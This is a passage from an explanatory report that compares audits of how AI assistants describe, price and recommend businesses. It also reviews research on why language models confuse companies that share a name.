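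Seer then checked the phone numbers in three ways. Only 27% matched the company's Google Business Profile, and 64% appeared on its customer service pages. When an answer cited a source, the number appeared on the cited page 93% of the time. The failure rate could therefore be 73%, 36% or 7%, depending on which source the numbers are checked against, and Seer used 36% in its title. Large companies have many numbers, so a Google profile may list head office when the caller wants customer service. Seer found three routes to different numbers for the hotel group IHG, and acknowledges that all of them may reach the company.

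The 7% is also an imperfect measure of error. The assistants rarely invented a number, but they could still repeat a wrong one, because 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites, where a number can be out of date or planted by a scammer. Seer's scores for individual assistants range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. They can't average to its overall result of 64%, so they must come from a different measure.

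Insites checked the phone numbers ChatGPT and Perplexity gave against businesses' Google profiles, which had matched badly in Seer's test. It found wrong numbers for 30.09% of the businesses ChatGPT recognized and 38.81% of those Perplexity recognized. The match may have been better than in Seer's test because a local business usually has fewer numbers than a bank. Insites acknowledges that a correct answer can count as an error if a business publishes special numbers to track which advertisement prompted a call, or if its owner has let the Google profile go out of date.

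The data an audit checks answers against can also favour one assistant. According to Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google*, the marketing firm SOCi found business profile information to be about 68% accurate on ChatGPT and Perplexity and 100% accurate on Gemini, which draws on Google Maps. If an auditor checks Gemini against Google's own listings, a perfect score may show only that Gemini repeats those listings. Insites' test of ChatGPT and Perplexity avoids this problem, as does Searchable's London test, which used other records.

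### Refusals and lenient marking

The audits with the most reassuring results counted refusals separately or set an easier test. Seer Interactive audited its own brand with 1,562 prompts about 87 facts. It found that 2.8% of the responses were inaccurate and 31.2% gave no answer. Of the responses that did answer, 95.9% were accurate. Searchable would have counted many of the refusals as inaccurate because the facts were public, which could have raised Seer's inaccuracy rate to as much as 34%.

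Refusals also change how the assistants compare. Claude had the lowest overall accuracy in Seer's test, at 52.6%, because it gave no answer 46.3% of the time. When it did answer, it was right in 2,893 of 2,952 cases, or 98%. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, had the highest rate of inaccurate answers, at 5.7%. A customer who wants a fact might prefer an assistant that answers more often, but a company worried about being misdescribed has reason to prefer Claude's behaviour.

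Seer is easier for an AI assistant to identify than most companies. It has more than 200 staff, has been in business since 2002 and works hard at being visible to AI. Its own website supplied 35% of the citations in the responses. An assistant would find far less about a kitchen fitter with a one-page website. Seer sells help with AI visibility, but its published result should reassure most of its clients, which makes deliberate exaggeration of the problem less likely.

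Victorious' *AI Recognizes 96% Of Brands But Mentions Almost None, New Study Finds*, a sponsored article on Search Engine Journal, reports an even more favorable figure. In the second quarter of 2026, Victorious, a search marketing agency, asked eight AI products to describe brands in law, healthcare, software, financial services and retail. It compared the descriptions with each brand's own website and labelled them correct, vague, outdated, wrong or not recognized. The 96% is a share of the 140 brands, out of 175, that had answers Victorious could evaluate.

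Victorious must have counted a brand as accurately described when some or most of the eight products got it right, although the article doesn't explain the rule. Its 96% figure can't mean that all eight described 96% of the brands correctly, because Meta AI recognized only 46% of the software brands, and Perplexity correctly recognized fewer than 55% of both the software and the retail brands. Searchable, by contrast, seems to have counted a business as misdescribed after a single bad answer. The two rules could produce 96% accuracy and 93% inaccuracy from the same set of answers.

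Victorious also has a different commercial interest from LLM Listed. It sells help with getting brands mentioned and argues that assistants already know most brands but don't recommend them, so a finding of high accuracy suits its pitch better than one of low accuracy.

### Prices

LLM Listed remarked that many of the prices it collected looked speculative or lacked an authoritative source. A small study from December 2026 allows a partial test of that claim. AIBuilder Marketplace, a directory of business software that also tracks prices, asked ChatGPT what 20 business tools cost and compared every amount in the answers with the vendor's pricing page, captured the same day.

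AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) excluded three answers because there was no usable capture of the page. Of the remaining 17, eight quoted at least one amount that did not appear on the page, eight quoted only amounts that did, and one quoted amounts that matched only in another currency. The 95% interval around 8 of 17 runs from 26% to 69%, so the study shows that unconfirmed prices are common, but not precisely how common.

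An amount that isn't on the pricing page may still be right, since it could come from a help article, another region or an annual price converted to a monthly one. AIBuilder Marketplace's *Report 05* (2026), the published dataset, adds that the capture reads the page as it first loads and can miss prices behind a tab or a switch between annual and monthly billing. The study therefore tests whether a buyer can trace a price, which was also LLM Listed's concern, not how many prices were false.

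AIBuilder Marketplace's *Who do AI engines cite for software pricing?* (2026) found that all 20 answers cited at least one source, and that 62 of the 73 citations led to the vendor's own site. LLM Listed's complaint about missing authoritative sources therefore seems too strong for software. The more likely problem is that an answer cites the right site but gives a figure the reader can't find on the pricing page.

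LLM Listed's sample probably included many businesses that publish no prices. That would explain why few of its pricing answers contained a figure, while every assessable ChatGPT answer about software did. Missing prices also lead assistants to dubious sources. *AI Agents Struggle To Read B2B Pricing, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test by the firm Siteline in which a Claude agent often turned to third-party sources when it couldn't find a vendor's price. LLM Listed's remark may therefore be fair for the trades it covered, even if it fits software less well.

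Asking a model for prices without web search mostly tests how it handles old information. Toolradar, a software directory that offers AI assistants a feed of verified prices, asked three models from memory for the cheapest paid plan of 70 products. In September 2026, according to Toolradar's *AI Assistants Name the Right SaaS Price Only 20% of the Time* (2026), 20.5% of the answers were correct, 14.8% were wrong and 64.8% gave no usable price. Many of the wrong prices were for an older or more expensive plan. For ChatGPT, for example, Claude gave the $20 price of the Plus plan, although OpenAI had since introduced an $8 plan. These errors are outdated or incomplete facts about the right company, so an audit of prices can find many errors even if the models never confuse one company with another.

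### The rates side by side

The table shows the figure from each audit that comes closest to a rate of mistaken identity. The last two rows cover all types of error, because neither Seer nor Victorious reported confusion separately.

| Audit | What it counted | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Listed | Company confused with a different business | 5% | Companies, probably |
| Searchable in London, small and medium firms, from Lagonsin | Brand name misattributed or confused | 4% | Unstated, almost certainly responses |
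| Searchable in London, large companies, from Lagonsin | Brand name misattributed or confused | 0.7% | Unstated, almost certainly responses |
| Searchable on high streets, from 365 Retail | Wrong brand attached to a shop's name | 2.5% | Responses |
| AIMCLEAR, Claude | One brand's trademarks credited to rivals | 8.2% | Responses |
| AIMCLEAR, Gemini and Perplexity | One brand's trademarks credited to rivals | 0% | Responses |
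| Insites, ChatGPT | No detail matched the business | 1.68% | Companies the assistant knew, apparently one answer each |
| Insites, Perplexity | No detail matched the business | 1.04% | Companies the assistant knew, apparently one answer each |
| WebMax Canada, excluding Augure | Wrong business identified | 0% (none of 16) | Companies |
| Seer Interactive | Any inaccurate answer about Seer | 2.8% | Responses |
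| Victorious | Description not accurate, for any reason | 4% | Companies |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how the audits define confusion. AIMCLEAR asked about products by name and counted answers that named the wrong owner, so a model could make this mistake even if it could correctly describe what the brand does. Insites counted an answer only if every detail was wrong. Its rates also cover each assistant separately. If a business counted as confused when either ChatGPT or Perplexity got every detail wrong, the rate would be between about 1.7% and 2.7%, depending on how much their errors overlapped. Adding Gemini and Claude, as in LLM Listed's study, could raise that rate but not lower it.

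Company size matters more for confusion than for other errors. Searchable's *The AI brand misinformation report* had staff at 1,704 companies check 32,556 AI statements about their own employer, and they marked 9.2% as false. The rate was 9.4% for companies with up to 50 staff and 6.3% for those with more than 250, a ratio of 1.5. In the London test, the ratio for confused names was nearly six. The two samples differ, and the companies in Searchable's report used its own tool. But the contrast makes sense, because famous companies change their prices as often as obscure ones, so an assistant can be out of date about either, but it has little reason to mistake a famous company for another.

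In the same report, the rejection rate varied with the kind of fact. Staff rejected 13.5% of statements about prices, 10.9% of those about funding and finances, and 4.8% of those about location. An audit that asks mainly about prices will therefore find more errors than one that asks mainly about location, even with the same companies and assistants. Searchable counted mistaken identity among the false statements but didn't publish what share of them it made up, although the employees who marked the statements were well placed to recognise a competitor's product or founder.

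Some of the models have since been replaced. AIMCLEAR tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, and by September Toolradar was testing Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 across ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 (Victorious, *AI recommends the brands it already cites*, 2026), after Seer had finished its five-week test and Searchable had published its London results. The audits by Searchable, Insites, WebMax Canada and LLM Listed name products rather than models, so their results are hard to tie to a particular version. Insites plans a new quarterly report covering seven assistants, which could show whether its rates have changed.

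Toolradar's price test is the only one of these studies to compare older and newer models. In August it tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a slightly larger set of products than it used for newer models in September. Wrong answers fell from about 44% with the older models to 14.8% with the newer ones, but correct answers rose only from 15.2% to 20.5%. Most of the improvement came from models declining to name a price. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception and still gave a wrong price in 35.7% of its answers. If newer models are equally cautious about companies they have little information about, they should confuse fewer of them when answering from memory. That caution would not help when a search returns pages about a different company with the same name.

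## Audits of the companies that assistants recommend

When a customer asks for a kitchen fitter in Leeds, the assistant chooses which companies to describe, and it tends to choose those with plenty written about them. An audit of recommended companies therefore leaves out most of the firms that assistants are most likely to confuse. This makes the assistants look more accurate than they would in an audit that asks about companies by name, which can include even the most obscure firms.

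### Which companies get recommended

Insites asked ChatGPT about 10,000 American businesses by name, and it recognized nearly all of them. When the questions named no company, ChatGPT never recommended 40.88% of the same businesses. Other studies found much larger shares of businesses that never appear. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and repeatedly put 96 questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search. 85.6% of the venues were not recommended in any of the 2,208 answers. SOCi found that ChatGPT recommended 1.2% of more than 350,000 business locations, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Visibility for Local Business*. These shares can't be compared because they depend on how many questions the researchers asked.

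In Bali, the odds of a recommendation were nearly twice as high for a venue with its own website as for a similar one without, and they rose with the number of reviews. The star rating made no detectable difference. Norly, which funded and ran the study, sells review-management and AI visibility tools to hospitality businesses, but it published its analysis plan before collecting the main data.

Retrieval also leaves out many software and service brands. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) sorted 533 brands by prominence. In one set-up, category leaders such as Salesforce appeared in the retrieved material for 77% of relevant questions, and regional firms for 3%. About half of the specialist and regional brands never appeared in some 37,000 runs. The researchers work for a firm that sells AI marketing.

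This can lower the measured error rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant would confuse 1% of 100 well-documented firms and 8% of 900 little-known ones if someone asked about each by name. The overall rate would be 7.3%. If the assistant recommends half of the well-documented firms but only one in 20 of the little-known ones, the expected rate among recommended firms is about 4.3%, although the assistant is no better at telling any of them apart.

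The form of the question probably helps too. If a customer asks for a kitchen fitter in Leeds, the assistant may start with a page about kitchen fitters there, where each company's name already appears with its trade. It could still mix in another firm's details, but it is unlikely to recommend a company for kitchens and then describe it as a payroll business.

### Empirank's audit

Five days after LLM Listed's announcement, Empirank, a firm that researches how businesses appear in AI answers, published an audit by its founder, James Tandy. The audit started with 3,000 businesses and kept those that a search-enabled OpenAI model recommended in reply to local questions. It then excluded nine recommendations that couldn't be safely matched to a specific business, leaving 182 businesses, about 6% of the original pool.

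According to PPC Land, the answers contained 1,515 statements about these businesses, of which 1,257 were factual claims that Empirank could test. Empirank gave each claim one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed correct | The evidence directly supported the claim | 749 | 59.6% |
| Unsupported | The evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted it | 479 | 38.1% |
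| Incorrect | The evidence contradicted it | 24 | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous | The wording or the evidence allowed no reliable decision | 5 | 0.4% |

The 24 incorrect claims affected 20 of the 182 businesses, or 11.0% (95% interval about 7% to 16%). Five businesses had at least one error that Empirank considered highly severe.

The 24 errors were spread across 20 businesses, so at most four businesses had more than one. This is some evidence that the assistants were not describing the wrong company altogether, because that would usually produce several errors at once. But facts about other companies could also be among the 479 unsupported claims. If a model credits the Leeds firm with a trade accreditation that belongs to the Cork firm, there may be no page that contradicts it. Empirank could confirm only five of the 26 accreditation claims (19.2%), and for most of the others it found no evidence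 either way.

Tandy rightly told PPC Land that "unsupported does not mean false", and he does not assume that unsupported claims are true either. The evidence settled 773 claims, of which 96.9% were correct and 24 were incorrect. If the other claims were wrong at the same rate, there would be about 39 incorrect claims in total. The true number may well be higher, since an assistant is more likely to be wrong about poorly documented facts.

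Claims were only slightly more likely to be confirmed when the recommendation cited a page. Empirank confirmed 59.9% of the claims in recommendations with a citation and 53.4% of those in recommendations without one, though only 12 businesses were in the uncited group. Each citation applied to a whole recommendation, so the cited page didn't necessarily support every sentence.

Empirank discloses that AI agents did the quality control, so false alarms are possible here too. If the agents wrongly rejected 1% of the true claims among the 773, about seven or eight of the 24 errors would be false alarms.

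### Identity claims and the nine missing businesses

Identity claims were the most accurate kind. Empirank confirmed 181 of 182 (99.5%). This appears at first to contradict LLM Listed's finding that assistants confuse 5% of companies with another business.

Empirank's published figures can't refute that finding, because Empirank removed the nine recommendations where confusion would be most likely to show. An answer that gives one company's name and another's address is hard to assign to either. Some of the nine, though, may have had names too common to trace. The published figures fit a confusion rate of 10 out of 191, or 5.2%, if all nine and the one unconfirmed identity claim were confusions, and a rate of zero if none of them were.

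Removing them was reasonable for Empirank's purpose, since nobody can check a telephone number without knowing whose it should be. Even if none of the nine had involved confusing one company with another, the result would cover only companies that the model recommended, whereas LLM Listed's 5% seems to include companies that no assistant would have mentioned unprompted.

The Bali study had the same problem on a larger scale. Pitenin used a program to match the names in the answers to the list of venues, and it left 12.1% of the mentions unmatched. In a hand-checked sample, the program picked the right venue about 98% to 99% of the time, and its mistakes involved similar names and short, ambiguous ones. An earlier version had made venues in the Foursquare directory look much more likely to be recommended. That effect disappeared when Pitenin corrected the name matching, which shows that an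 auditor's software can also confuse companies often enough to change a result.

### Closed and invented businesses

Outdated information can make a recommendation useless. The assistants in the Bali audit recommended 14 permanently closed venues a total of 93 times, while only one name looked invented, accounting for 10 of 12,439 mentions. Closed venues still have reviews and appear in travel articles, both of which are associated with being recommended. Empirank classified no claims as outdated, perhaps because the pages it used as evidence were as old as the model's sources.

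VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, from early 2026, reports more serious problems. It covers 345 questions about places in more than 50 cities and checks each recommended place against Google Search and Google Maps. When Claude answered without web search, one in five of its recommended places was invented, closed or in the wrong location. Of the five yoga studios it listed for one Portland neighbourhood, four didn't exist. VOYGR says even the best performer, an OpenAI model with search, recommended invented, closed or wrongly located places 8% of the time. That figure seems to come from an accuracy score that counts each bad place twice, so the true share is probably lower. VOYGR used Gemini to mark the answers. It also sells a service that checks whether recommended businesses exist and are open.

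### How often assistants name the same companies

LLM Listed also reported that all four assistants gave consistent recommendations for only 46% of companies. BusySeed's *Do AI Engines Recommend the Same Companies?* found far less agreement. BusySeed, a marketing agency that sells AI visibility work, put 2,500 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in May 2026. It counted each company once for every question where at least one assistant named it, which gave 56,819 question-company pairs. Only one assistant named the company in 88.4% of these pairs, two did in 8.4%, and all three did in 3.2%.

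Counting this way makes the disagreement look somewhat larger, because a company that all three assistants named counts only once. Of the assistants' 65,241 individual mentions, 77% were of a company that neither of the other two named. BusySeed's claim to have analysed 170,457 answers is also misleading, because 2,500 questions to three assistants produce 7,500 answers. The larger number is exactly three times 56,819, so it counts each pairing once per assistant. BusySeed adds that no company was invisible on all three assistants, but this had to be true because its list contains only companies that at least one of them had named.

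BusySeed acknowledges that it asked each question once and didn't measure how much an assistant's answers vary between runs. That variation can be large. In the 11,573-answer study that ConsumerAffairs covered, about half of the brands changed when a question was repeated. The marketing agency Fractl ran that study, as well as a test with an invented company.

Variation of that size can produce a lot of apparent disagreement between assistants. If one assistant named the same five companies in every run, plus five it never repeated, three runs would name 20 different companies, 15 of them only once. An auditor who labelled the runs ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would report that 75% of the companies came from only one assistant. All three runs would still share 25% of the companies, compared with BusySeed's 3.2%, so real differences between the assistants probably contributed to BusySeed's result.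 But its questions may also have produced less stable lists than Fractl's did.

### Why one run is not enough

Chance alone could have produced LLM Listed's 46%, and asking each question again would test that. Suppose an auditor asks ChatGPT and Gemini once about each company, and they disagree about half of them. Both assistants may be giving random verdicts, or each may have fixed verdicts that differ from the other's, and the auditor can't tell which from one run. On a second run, an assistant giving random verdicts will contradict its earlier answers half the time, while one with fixed verdicts will repeat them all.

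Auditors can't remove the variation by setting a model's randomness to zero. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, cites tests in which outputs still varied at that setting because of arithmetic rounding and the way hardware processes requests in batches.

In a study of 250 companies, two runs per question would give a fair estimate of how often assistants contradict themselves, but a conclusion about one company requires many more runs. If an assistant recommends Smith Ltd in 5 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its true rate is 24% to 76%. With 50 of 100, the interval narrows to 40% to 60%.

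Researchers who repeated their questions found that the lists of recommended companies differ both between models and between runs of the same model. Jack and colleagues cite overlaps of 0.50 to 0.61 between repeated runs on one model, and a lower overlap of about 0.35 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Overlap is the number of companies on both lists divided by the number of different companies across the two, so two lists of ten with five names in common score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

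The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of assistant. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports an overlap of only 0.29 when researchers made a cosmetic change to a question, such as "best CRM" to "top CRM", and 0.14 when they added a requirement. Auditors who word their questions differently for each assistant or company could mistake this effect for inconsistency.

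Time seems to matter less, at least over short periods. When Pitenin repeated 16 of the Bali questions two weeks later, the new answers overlapped with the old ones about as much as repeated answers from the original week overlapped with each other. BusySeed's *Does the Company AI Recommends First Stay the Same?* followed 160 questions over 15 weeks, and the company an assistant named first changed in 56.4% of week-to-week comparisons. Given Pitenin's result, most of these changes may be random variation rather than a steady change in what the assistants know.

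Despite this variation, assistants have fairly stable favourites. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, asked three systems 250 questions about five industries, five times each, and compared the brand each system named most often. All three had the same favourite for 57.2% of questions in February 2026 and 60.8% in September. Agreement is more likely in this test than in BusySeed's, because Żatuchin counted only ten chosen brands per industry and some questions named a brand. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) also found stable preferences. In at least half of its topics, each of three assistants put its favourite in the top five more than 80% of the time.

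The same assistants could therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on what an auditor counts. LLM Listed's 46% would be surprisingly high if the study counted any difference between the lists, but unremarkable if it counted only whether the assistants shared a favourite.

### Different recommendations, descriptions and facts

Because LLM Listed's wording covers both descriptions and recommendations, the 46% may mix several kinds of disagreement. ChatGPT might recommend Smith Ltd for a new kitchen while Gemini recommends three other Leeds fitters, and neither is wrong if all four companies do good work. The studies of recommendation lists can't show whether assistants describe companies differently. SparkToro and Gumshoe had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times but didn't collect data on how the assistants described each brand, according to MediaPost. BusySeed recorded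 only which companies the assistants named and in what order.

Assistants can also give different descriptions of a company that are all true but incomplete. ChatGPT might call Smith Ltd a kitchen fitter and Gemini might call it a bathroom renovator, when the firm does both.

If ChatGPT places a firm's only head office in Leeds and Gemini places it in Cork, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement shows an error only when the answers cannot both be true, and an auditor still needs reference facts to find out which assistant made it.

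LLM Listed's other figures don't show how much of the inconsistency came from contradictory facts. The assistants identified the headquarters correctly in 85% of responses. If their failures were independent, all four would be right for 52% of companies (0.85⁴), so failures on this one fact could explain most of the reported inconsistency. If all four assistants failed on the same companies, they would all be right for 85%. Some failures may also have been non-answers, which wouldn't contradict the other assistants' answers.

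Agreement also doesn't show that the assistants are right. VOYGR asked for help booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had permanently closed. All seven combinations of model and search setting gave booking advice, so they would get a perfect score in an audit of consistency.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, comes closer to testing for contradictory facts, although it isn't about companies. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff checked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, judging whether the answers were accurate, up to date, open about their sources, consistent and fair on civic matters. These questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

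Many answers were reliable, and Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. But chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. This last error resembles company confusion because the chatbot applies a real rule to the wrong place. The benchmark gives no rate for company confusion, but it suggests that factual answers are much more consistent than lists of recommended brands.

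When a factual answer changes, the cause may be new information. In a trial that Full Fact reported in August 2026, every chatbot that had been wrong about a fake Ryanair picture answered correctly after the charity published its fact check. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, corrected another error but then produced the false claim that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Asking once a day can't distinguish such an update from random variation, but asking several times on the same day, before and after the new page appears, could.

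## Why a model's memory merges two names

An assistant that doesn't search relies only on the model's memory. That memory is billions of numbers, which training adjusted until the model was good at predicting text. Training on passages about Smith Ltd of Leeds adjusted many of the same numbers as training on passages about Smith Ltd of Cork.

### From a name to its associations

Before a model processes a question, software cuts the question into tokens, which are short, frequent strings of characters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. When asked how many Ds the word contains, one of DeepSeek's own models answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. "Smith Ltd" probably becomes two or three tokens, which are the same whichever firm the customer means.

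The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, so the vector at the end of the name reflects the whole name and any earlier words in the question. The layers also add what the model learned to associate with that name in training. If passages about Smith Ltd usually went on to mention payroll, "payroll" becomes a probable word in the answer. The model writes one token at a time, and once it has written "payroll", the rest of the description tends to fit that word.

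A much simplified calculation shows why the model favours the better-documented firm. Suppose the training text mentioned the payroll company in Cork 950 times and the kitchen fitter in Leeds 50 times, and the model's associations follow those proportions. Given only the name, the model would describe the payroll company 95% of the time. Now suppose the customer adds "in Leeds", and "Leeds" appears in 60% of the passages about the fitter and 1% of those about the payroll company. Then 30 passages about the fitter match the question, against 9.5 about the payroll company, and the model would describe the fitter about three times in four. But if the fitter had only 5 mentions and the payroll company 995, about 3 passages about the fitter would match, against 10 about the payroll company. The model would then usually describe the payroll company, even though the customer had named the fitter's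 town. Adding "in Leeds" multiplies the odds in the fitter's favour by 60, which is not enough once the payroll company has more than 60 times as many mentions.

In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had to distinguish between things that share a name when they built a database from GPT-5.1's memory. They asked the model for facts about one person, then about everything those facts mentioned, and so on. Earlier projects of this kind identified each entry by its name, which merges Munich, the city, with *Munich*, the 2005 film. The new database has about 1.6 million entries, of which 131,990, or roughly one in 12, share their exact name with at least one other. More than 300 different faculties are named "Faculty of Law".

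To fix this, they gave each entry a number and a short description, and included the description whenever they asked the model about the entry. In hand-checked samples, 98 of 100 decisions to treat two uses of a name as the same thing were right, as were all 100 decisions to keep two namesakes apart. A customer who types "Smith Ltd, the kitchen fitter" helps the model in a similar way. But the samples contain only things that the model itself had mentioned, so they can't show what happens with a firm that rarely appeared in its training data.

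### Whether models keep namesakes apart

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski write that language models have no native representation of entities, meaning particular people, places or organizations. Measurements inside some older, smaller models suggest that this claim is too strong.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, used about 160,000 English sentences in which each name is labeled with the entity it refers to. They gave each sentence twice in a row to GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 2, so that each model had already processed the whole sentence when it reached the name again. They recorded the vector at the end of that second mention.

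They then measured whether the vectors for each entity lie close together and apart from those of other entities. The combined score is 1 if every entity has a cluster to itself, and it falls as the clusters mix. For names that several entities share, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on average across all levels of ambiguity. For entities that go by several names, they scored between 0.66 and 0.8. Baselines that ignore context did much worse. Before scoring, the researchers reduced each vector to 20 numbers with a technique that emphasises the differences between labelled groups, which may have made the scores too high.

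A model separates two things that share a name as it processes the sentence. At the bottom of one Llama 2 model, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state are mixed together, but eight layers up they are clearly apart. The model's score for shared names rises from 0.38 to 0.87 over the same layers. The model relies on the surrounding words to separate the names, and a question like "What does Smith Ltd do?" supplies hardly any.

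The high scores are less reassuring for small firms than they look. Sakata and colleagues measured a name's ambiguity by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the name's mentions that refer to entity i. Two entities with equal shares give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), while a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. A name that one entity dominates therefore counts as barely ambiguous, although for the entity with the other 1% it is the most dangerous kind of name to have. The researchers also dropped every entity with fewer than five mentions, and many small firms might not have passed that test.

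One of their experiments did concern organizations. They had a Llama 2 model complete sentences about the founding dates and headquarters of 20 organizations whose various names look alike and 20 whose names look very different. On average, 71% of the completions for an organization agreed when its names were similar, compared with 39% when they were dissimilar. This shows that a model can fail to connect what it learned about one company under two names, though that isn't in itself confusing one company with another. A customer may well get different answers about a company depending on whether they type its trading name or its registered name.

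Good separation inside a model also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In another test, Sakata and colleagues inserted the vector for one entity into a question that asked which of two entities it was. The larger Llama 2 model chose correctly about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did better with well-separated entities, but the correlation was only 0.18, so separation accounted for about 3% of the variation.

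### Having both facts and choosing wrongly

A model may give a wrong answer about a company because it never learned the right one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models also give wrong answers when they have learned the facts. Their main test, Scientist QA, is about people with similar biographies.

The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia, removed the names, and had software find the pairs with the most similar profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten.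 After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

Each model answered every question twice without web search, once given only the two names and once given both full profiles. In separate conversations, it also answered two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did.

| Model and setting | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles | Both separate facts right | Wrong although both facts were right |
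|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
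| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

The last column is a share of the questions on which the model got both separate facts right. For Claude with little thinking, 61% of all errors came on such questions. Complete ignorance of the deciding fact explains very few errors, since no model had both separate facts wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors. Gemini's low rates deserve some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

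Lucky guesses explain some of the last column, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right without knowing the answer. Claude with little thinking got exactly one of the two facts right for 667 questions. If it knew one fact and guessed the other in all of these, it would have guessed correctly about as often, putting a similar number of questions in the group with both facts right. At the same error rate, those questions would account for about 266 of the 424 errors in that group. The same calculation for Gemini with more thinking explains only 18 of 74. So some of the errors seem to come from models that knew both facts but failed to use them.

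Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute this to competing associations. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often training linked each candidate to the relevant kind of fact. The question's wording can shift those odds, but a large enough imbalance in those links will outweigh it. Einstein is linked to physics prizes so often that the word "never" in a question may not stop a model from naming him. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data or the commercial models' inner workings, so their explanation fits the errors but is unconfirmed.

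Fame alone doesn't explain these errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia article. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the errors, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 with more thinking got 8.2% of questions wrong when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. This is probably because models recall what a famous person did more reliably, and so can rule that person out more easily. In all eight settings, models that had only one of the two facts did worse when the missing fact was the one that ruled out the wrong candidate.

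This complicates, but doesn't refute, the idea that a model always answers about the better-documented firm. Einstein and Witten have different names, and the question contains both. A customer who asks about Smith Ltd uses a name that two firms share and doesn't indicate that there is a choice between them, so less in the question prompts the model to recall the facts that would rule out the larger firm.

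The models' reported confidence also gave little warning of wrong answers. Most models reported somewhat lower confidence when they were wrong, but DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers. All eight settings failed on the same ten questions. If errors at these rates were independent, all eight settings would almost never fail on even one question together. Two settings of the same model are hardly independent, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that errors cluster.

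The researchers extended the test to 500 questions each about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 got 7.2% of the questions about athletes wrong, 9.6% of those about musicians and 17.4% of those about buildings, though it had both separate facts right for 85% of the questions in each group. So mix-ups between similar entities aren't limited to questions about scientists, or even about people. The extension didn't include companies.

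### Why the model answers instead of declining

A model with almost no information about the Leeds firm could say so. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether the model says so. The mechanism involves features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers can link to a concept.

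In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it has no record of such a person. When the researchers artificially switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

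The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't help write, though it declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher. Familiar-name features were weakly active in Karpathy's case, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer there too.

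A shared company name could set off the same failure. Suppose the name "Smith Ltd" is familiar to the model because of the Cork firm. When a user asks about the Leeds firm, the familiar-name features suppress the refusal, and the model answers from its associations with the Cork firm. If no other firm had used the name, the model might have declined to answer.

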